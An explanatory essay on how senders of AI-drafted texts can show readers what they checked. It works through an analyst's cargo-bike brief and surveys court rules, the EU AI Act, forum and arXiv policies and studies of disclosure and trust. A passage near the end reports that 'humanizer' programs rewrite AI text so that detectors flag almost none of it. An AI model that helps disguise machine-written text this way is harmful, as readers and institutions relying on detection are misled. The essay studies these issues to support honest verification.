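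The order also mentions a stricter rule from another judge in the case, who required a certificate that the lead trial lawyer had "personally verified the content's accuracy". Nobody had provided the certificate or done the verification. Signing such a certificate falsely is riskier than giving a false general assurance, because the certificate names a person and an act. But the lead lawyer could have opened the same link, confirmed the same support and signed in good faith with the wrong title still in the footnote. When a sender reports having checked the citations, a reader would have to ask what the sender compared. A source's existence, title, page numbers and support for the claim each need a separate check, and this team reported checking all of them except the title.

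### Editorial responsibility in the EU's AI Act

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses AI professionally to generate text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is artificially generated. Disclosure isn't required if the text has had "human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

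The exemption requires a review process and a responsible party, but it sets no standard for accuracy or for how thorough the review must be. An editor who read an article once could argue that this was enough. In December 2025, the European Commission published a first draft of a voluntary code of practice. Under that draft, publishers who rely on the exemption would keep a record of who holds editorial responsibility, what staff and procedures they have for review, when someone approved the text and which version they approved. Such a record could show a regulator that a named editor approved an article, but not whether the editor had checked the facts in it.

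The rule doesn't cover the cargo-bike brief, because the analyst sent it to one client rather than publishing it. A trade magazine could print the brief without a label if an editor had reviewed the text and the magazine had taken responsibility for it. To a reader, a missing label could mean that a person wrote the article, that the magazine reviewed an AI's text and took responsibility for it, or that the magazine broke the law. The reader has someone to complain to in the first two cases, but the 11% figure could be wrong in any of the three.

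A label doesn't show that an article is unreliable, because a publisher might verify every claim and label the text anyway. Another publisher might only skim the text, accept responsibility and publish it without a label. Editorial control can also miss a plausible error, even at a good newspaper. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that in 2026 the New York Times printed a quotation from the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre that was actually an AI's summary of his views, in words he had never used. To catch the error, an editor would have had to look for the original speech or interview.

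### Twenty minutes for a thousand words

The strictest of these rules came from a discussion forum. In 2025, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* said that authors who used a model as a writing assistant "must vouch for everything in the result" and add significant value of their own. They had to leave out any information they couldn't verify, hadn't verified or didn't understand. The policy also set a rough guideline of at least one minute per 50 words, which the moderators thought was enough to read the text several times and edit it significantly.

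For a 1,000-word post, that makes 20 minutes. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the author could read the post almost five times. If the post contains 20 claims that take three minutes each to look up, checking them all takes an hour. An author who read the post once, in a little over four minutes, and spent the rest of the time on lookups could check five claims. If two of the 20 were false, five random lookups would find at least one of them 45% of the time.

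The guideline was only a minimum, so it didn't contradict the demand to verify everything. But the two require very different amounts of work, and an author in a hurry will remember the number. One commenter read the policy as allowing authors to give a model a vague prompt and then proofread the result. A moderator replied that such a post would almost certainly fail because it would be written in a model's typical style.

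That reply shows that the moderators could enforce the rule against a chatbot's style, which they could recognise, but couldn't see whether an author had spent 20 minutes or opened a source. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, they admitted that the ban on the typical style had worked as a ban on AI writing in general, which they had enforced fairly consistently on new users and "very inconsistently" on existing ones. If readers had known that a post complied with every part of the 2025 rule, they could have relied on it a good deal, since the author would have verified all 20 claims. In practice, they could tell only that moderators looking at its style had let it through.

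The 2026 rules dropped the time requirement. Anything a model wrote or substantially rewrote must now go in a visible block that names the model, even if a human edited it afterwards. The moderators adopted this rule mainly so readers could take the remaining words as the author's own testimony. Light editing by a model is exempt. So are facts, arguments and examples the author found with a model's help, as long as the author states them in their own words.

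The exemption for facts matters most for accuracy. If an author asks a chatbot how fast the German market grew, reads "11%" and writes a new sentence with that number, it counts as human writing and needs no block. An author who looks up all 20 figures but keeps the model's wording has to put the whole text in a block. Readers therefore can't tell from the presence or absence of a block whether anyone has consulted a source. A block means that the author isn't presenting the wording as their own, and the author should at least be able to explain and defend any text outside it.

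### Why the EA Forum stopped asking authors

The EA Forum, a discussion site about effective altruism (using evidence to do as much good as possible), first required authors who had used AI to write a post to disclose this at the top. The moderators dropped the rule on 3 July 2026, saying it had failed in two ways (EA Forum, 2026). Some authors added disclosures they didn't need, because they had used AI only for research or not at all. Others put little effort into posts that a model had generated, but added a note claiming that they had substantially edited and endorsed the text.

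As a result, the notes no longer distinguished careful authors from careless ones. Anyone can easily write "I edited this heavily and stand by it" or have a model write it, and an author who has only skimmed a draft may believe it. The moderators had been settling doubtful cases with Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote, and had found it remarkably accurate. The site now automatically labels posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text get no label, and authors can dispute their labels.

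This makes the label harder to fake, but the label covers less than the old notes tried to. The forum's own advice describes two authors who ask a model for statistics on different countries' laws about gestation crates (narrow cages for pregnant pigs). One checks the sources, as the moderators recommend, and the other doesn't, which they discourage. If both write the post themselves, neither gets a label. A commenter complained that the policy misses people who repeat a model's mistakes in their own words and marks people who verified everything but let the model draft. Another replied that they cared about hearing a human voice and would leave bad research to the forum's voting system. Both describe the label correctly. It can help readers avoid a machine's prose, but it is little help in judging whether the statistics are right.

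### What leftover chatbot phrases prove

Other sites have tried to identify unreviewed text from signs on the page. Since August 2025, administrators of the English Wikipedia have been able to delete a page without the usual week of discussion if it shows that a model wrote it and no human gave it a reasonable review. The evidence listed in the rule includes words that the chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article", and citations of books or papers that don't exist or have nothing to do with the subject.

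The preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, has long held authors responsible for everything in their papers, however it was produced. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a penalty for authors whose papers contain incontrovertible evidence that they didn't check a model's output. The examples were again invented references and leftover remarks by the chatbot. Offenders can't post for a year, and after that they can post only papers that a reputable journal or conference has already accepted. The argument for such a severe penalty is that if authors missed something so obvious, readers can't trust anything else in the paper.

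That inference is usually sound. A person who reads a page attentively will almost always delete "Would you like me to make any changes?", so a page that still contains it has probably had no attentive reader. Invented references are weaker evidence, because reading a reference list doesn't expose them. They show that nobody looked the references up, but an author may have read the whole paper carefully without doing that. The footnote in *Concord* complicates this further, because its title and authors were false but the lawyers had apparently read the article it linked to.

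The absence of the listed evidence doesn't show that an author checked a paper. An author can search a draft for leftover chatbot remarks in a few seconds and test 30 links in a few minutes, and so remove that evidence without checking whether the sources support the claims. Courts face the same limit when they apply Rule 11. According to Ropes & Gray, a Delaware judge in November 2025 had serious concerns about a man who had apparently generated his filings with AI, but declined to sanction him, partly because nobody had clearly shown a hallucination or a glaring misstatement in them. He may have verified every line, or he may have made errors too plausible for anyone to notice.

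The cargo-bike brief would pass both Wikipedia's and arXiv's tests if the analyst had corrected the market shares and removed any dead links. It contains no chatbot remarks, and nothing about its growth rate looks unusual.

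## What can a sender do or say that gives the reader more to rely on?

The analyst can tell the client more about the cargo-bike brief than most of these rules require. The client learns most from practices that are easy for a sender who has checked the text and hard for one who hasn't. For example, the analyst could state the growth rate given in the trade association's table, which someone who had never opened the table would have to make up. A note saying "reviewed by a human" is less useful to the client, because anyone can write it in two seconds.

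### A note on what the analyst checked

*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), which evaluates an AI tool for reviewing research literature, warns that a checkpoint people merely click through produces "the appearance of oversight without its substance". "Reviewed by a human" has the same weakness, because it is true of a skim as well as a full check. The analyst could send a note like this instead:

> A language model drafted this brief. On 3 December I compared three claims that your decision depends on with their sources: last year's sales, the growth rate and the closing date of the subsidy scheme. The draft gave growth as 11%, but the trade association's table gives 7% for unit sales, so I corrected the figure. I then picked three of the other 17 claims at random and found all three in the sources linked beside them. I have not checked the remaining 14. I searched for recent news about the three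 largest makers and added that the biggest has filed for insolvency. I have not looked for makers missing from the list.

The client can now rely on the three figures that matter most to the plan, and knows that nobody has looked up 14 of the others. The analyst also explains how they chose the six claims, so the client needn't suspect that the analyst picked the easiest ones.

The analyst also helps the reader by mentioning the 11%. If the analyst had corrected the error silently, the reader would have had no warning that other claims might be wrong. In the earlier example where half of all drafts are unreliable, one error in six checked claims would suggest that about two of the 14 unchecked claims are also wrong, if the six are typical of the draft.

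Writing the note takes little time compared with the checking. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people used a set of checking tools on a data-heavy article and reached an average of six verdicts in 24 minutes, or about four minutes per verdict. At that speed, the analyst's six lookups would take 24 minutes, and checking all 20 claims would take about 80 minutes.

If the analyst lies about a particular table, the lie is easy to expose. An honest analyst should also name what they compared, such as the figure and its unit, because a check can miss part of an item, as when Anthropic's lawyers checked a footnote but missed its false title. The client also needs to know where the analyst looked for omissions and where they didn't, since only the search for news turned up the insolvency.

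### Links that readers seldom open

The note is more useful if the client can repeat the checks by following a link beside each claim. Experiments with chatbots suggest that most people wouldn't open the links.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students used ChatGPT's references the most, but their hover rate was only about 22% and their click rate about 12%. They still mostly rated their satisfaction with the answers above 4 out of 5.

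In *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 people wrote a short essay with an AI research assistant and had to cite at least four sources. The assistant showed each of them about 26 citations. Many hovered over citations to see a preview, but on average they opened a source less than once per round of conversation. In the layout where previews popped up on hovering, people cited 5.4 sources on average and opened a source only 1.2 times.

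A client with money at stake may check more carefully than these participants did, but professional readers don't always check either. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers did not thoroughly check a paper's references.

Links can persuade people who never open them. *Search Arena* (2025) found that users preferred chatbot answers with more citations. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested source and confidence labels in an experiment with 5,151 participants. The labels slightly changed people's first impressions of an answer, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. One person interviewed for the same paper took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that". A client could easily assume the same of a brief with 20 links, but a model can supply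 20 links in seconds, and some may lead to real pages that don't support the claims.

The analyst can make checking easier by copying the supporting passage into the brief, next to the claim. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested something similar. They asked 162 Americans to judge 15 answers that an AI had extracted from three science articles. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group could open the full articles, a second saw three paragraphs that a search program had picked for each answer, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer.

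| What people saw | Time per correct judgement | Wrong answers they caught | Right answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 74% | 91% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 81% | 84% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 41% | 98% |

The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The paragraphs saved time without making people miss more errors, but people rejected more right answers, perhaps because the evidence was sometimes elsewhere in the article. With the AI explanations, people missed more than half of the wrong answers. The researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. But an analyst who asks a model why the growth rate is right and pastes the reply into the brief gives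 the client the same kind of justification.

At 33 seconds per claim, the client could check all 20 claims in 11 minutes. Market statistics are harder to read than popular science, so it would take longer than that, but probably still well under the hour the client would need without the passages.

Other experiments suggest that showing the evidence helps. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot linked its claims about data to the steps of the analysis behind them. People found correct claims more believable, and incorrect ones less so, than when they saw no explanation. But readers may accept a passage too easily. Some participants in *Show me the evidence* (2026) found evidence more credible when it contained statistics, although nothing showed where the statistics came from. The analyst also has to copy the passage from the source personally,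 because a model may invent the quotation, as happened in court filings that judges have penalised.

### Asking a second AI to check

If readers do little checking, the sender has more reason to check the text with a second AI system before sending it. Two benchmarks published in November 2026 measured how many planted errors AI reviewers caught in scientific papers.

In Litvak's psychology benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the 100 errors, while the worst system caught 30. Combining different systems raised the total to 93, but running the same model three times found no additional errors. GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper, while Refine.ink, a commercial service, cost about $50 and caught 57 errors.

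Litvak created one of the seven omissions that every system missed by deleting the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. An AI reviewer might similarly check every figure in the cargo-bike brief but not whether any of the makers is insolvent.

GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about seven for every planted error it caught, and Litvak didn't measure how many of the others were false alarms rather than real flaws. Sorting through 51 comments on one document may take a sender longer than checking the most important claims by hand.

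Litvak also reports spot-checking the planted errors but not going through all 100 by hand, and admits that a few may be wrong. Readers can therefore treat the figure of 71 as approximate.

The second benchmark, *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers. The best systems caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. This benchmark did measure false alarms, by having the systems review copies without planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the comments on these copies were clearly false. Comments about mathematics were false much more often, 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

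The systems were good at catching numerical errors, and the best caught 91% of them, so a good AI reviewer would probably notice market shares that add up to 130%. Misquoted sources, which are more like the 11% growth rate, were harder to catch. In the astrophysics papers, Skepthical caught 47% of them, and no other system caught more than 27%. Skepthical was built by the benchmark's creators and designed to open the cited papers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could have downloaded the papers too, but never did.

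In machine learning, three systems that didn't have to open the cited papers caught 58% to 60% of the misquotations, apparently because the models had already learned the literature in training. A model is unlikely to have learned as much about the German cargo-bike market, so an AI that checks the brief has to open the sources.

Claude Code also caught far more of the astrophysics errors after detailed instructions (61%) than after a one-sentence request (29%). "An AI checked this" is therefore nearly as vague as "reviewed by a human". The analyst should say which system they used, whether it opened the sources, what it flagged and what they did about it.

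Peer reviewers in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) suggested having AI check minor citations and personally checking those that are critical to a paper. The analyst could divide the work the same way and have an AI look up the 14 claims the note lists as unchecked. Models newer than those in the two benchmarks would probably catch more errors, but the analyst should still look for omissions personally.

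### Software that makes the sender pause

A sender who intends to check may still press send too soon. *Cognitive forcing functions* are meant to prevent this by making people respond to a prompt before they can accept an AI's work.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two such prompts on 214 people, who reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted mistake, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth got no prompt.

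People who had to identify an assumption accepted faulty work less often than those who got the what-if prompt, although participants rated the what-if prompt as more helpful. But neither group differed significantly from people who got no prompt. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, those who had to identify an assumption were less likely to judge the work correctly than people who got no prompt. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that either prompt would have stopped the analyst from sending the 11%.

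Ghosh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with better results, in which making people consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong reduced their over-reliance on it. However, people tended to find the most effective prompts frustrating. For the cargo-bike brief, a more useful prompt might ask the analyst to paste in the source of each figure, because the client could then see the sources but would learn nothing if the software only made the analyst pause.

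### Labels and detectors

Labels such as "AI-generated" and programs that detect AI text can at best show who wrote the words, not whether anyone verified the claims.

Labels can also make unlabelled material more convincing. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe the false claims those images illustrated. But the labels also made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI-generated images.

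Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested detectors on 642 published abstracts. They had Gemini 3 Flash reword each abstract to improve the prose. Pangram, the detector that the EA Forum uses, flagged 64% of the reworded abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 38% and 49%. Neither flagged any of the original 2013–15 abstracts, written before people could use chatbots for this, so the detectors were evidently responding to the model's wording.

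This rewording went beyond correcting grammar, because the instructions asked for more human-sounding prose and at least some changes, but the ideas were still the original authors' own. When Gemini wrote new abstracts from the articles alone, Pangram flagged 97% of them. So a reader can't tell from a flag whether the model did all the writing or only polished it.

Karr and colleagues then ran the AI-written texts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detection. The two detectors flagged at most 4% of the results. A careful analyst who lets a model tidy a page of verified figures is therefore more likely to be flagged than a careless one who uses a humanizer. The humanizer may also introduce errors. Karr and colleagues didn't test whether it preserved meaning. If it changed "unit sales" to "revenue" after the analyst's check, the 7% would be wrong again.

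### Showing that the sender understands

Karr and colleagues recommend that universities look at drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation of the work. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has begun to require such an explanation. Every paper for the 2027 conference needs a video in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee argues that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may still use AI, but authors can submit at most five papers, and the submissions are public, with the authors' names attached. The public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, roughly twice as many as usual.

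Authors who don't understand their paper will find it harder to make a convincing video, but a model can write them a script. Understanding also doesn't make a result true, since an author can clearly explain a proof that contains a sign error. Checking a proof by computer can show that it is correct, but not that its author understands it.

A conversation is harder to prepare for than a video. The client could phone the analyst, pick three of the 20 claims and ask where each came from. An analyst who has looked up all 20 can answer within a minute or two, while one who only skimmed them has to start searching. Because the client picks the claims, the analyst can't prepare by checking only three easy ones. The client can also ask what the brief leaves out, and an analyst who knows the market may remember the insolvency. A ten-minute call is manageable for one client, but if every brief had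 15 readers, the calls would take up much of the analyst's week. A conference with 1,665 papers has the same problem, which a video avoids because authors only have to record it once.

### Does honesty cost the sender trust?

An analyst who sends the specimen note admits that a model drafted the brief and that nobody has checked 14 of the claims. A competitor could send the same brief without a note, and the client might well trust the competitor more.

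Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants and found that people trust someone less after that person discloses using AI. *Unspectacular Feed* reports that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) adds that trust fell whether or not participants already suspected AI use, because disclosure made the work seem less legitimate. According to *LLM or Human?* (2026), the drop was smaller among people with a positive view of AI.

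Later studies of labels mostly agree. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment with a nationally representative British sample, found that readers judged texts about policies to be less accurate when they carried an AI label, though the labels didn't significantly change support for the policies.

Senders who don't disclose their use of AI avoid this penalty as long as nobody notices. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers trusted unlabelled AI-altered posts as much as human-written ones and were only slightly better than chance at telling them apart.

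Saying that a person reviewed the text may not restore readers' trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), 40 people read news articles with no note about AI, a one-line note or a detailed one. The detailed notes described what the AI had done, stated that human editors had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. These notes lowered readers' trust and willingness to subscribe, while the one-line notes did not. Even so, about two-thirds of participants said they preferred the detailed notes.

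The detailed notes combined several kinds of information, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of mentioning human review. The notes also didn't identify any fact that an editor had checked. But Prajod and colleagues found that people looked up an article's source more often when the article had a note, and most often when the note was detailed. These readers also trusted the articles less.

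Readers who trust a text less can also judge it better. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments on a five-point scale. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as treating a tradition as proof. People had written all of the comments with AI assistance, but the labels varied. Participants gave the faulty comments about 3.4 points when the label named a human author, with or without AI assistance, and 2.4 to 2.6 when it named an AI or an "AI with human assistance", or when there was no label. Sound comments got similar ratings under every label.

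People who saw a human label also trusted the commenter more and spent about three minutes less on the task. The label closest to a reviewed AI draft was "AI with human assistance", and readers were nearly as critical of comments with that label as of those labelled "AI". A client who knows that a model drafted the brief may also look harder at the growth rate. That is fair if the analyst only skimmed the draft, but unfair if they looked up all 20 claims.

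Senders who admit that they have checked nothing can annoy readers with good reason. *If You are Asking for Human Attention, Demonstrate Human Effort* describes how its author proposed a design and received an AI's critique of it from a teammate, who added, "I didn't read this, so it might not be entirely accurate". The blogger wondered why the critique deserved attention if the teammate hadn't found it worth reading. The disclaimer was honest and made clear how little the blogger could rely on the text, but it left all the checking to the blogger. The blogger now labels AI text and adds personal commentary before sending it to colleagues.

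AI systems may penalise disclosure less than people do. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found no significant change in AI reviewers' ratings when a paper disclosed AI help with writing, code or research. It found some evidence of lower ratings when a paper credited an AI agent or author.

None of these experiments tested a note that lists which claims the sender compared with a source, so it is unclear whether the analyst's note would make up for admitting that a model drafted the brief. Clients can reduce the penalty for honesty by asking every consultant for such a note. An analyst who then omits the note will probably look worse than one who admits to 14 unchecked claims.
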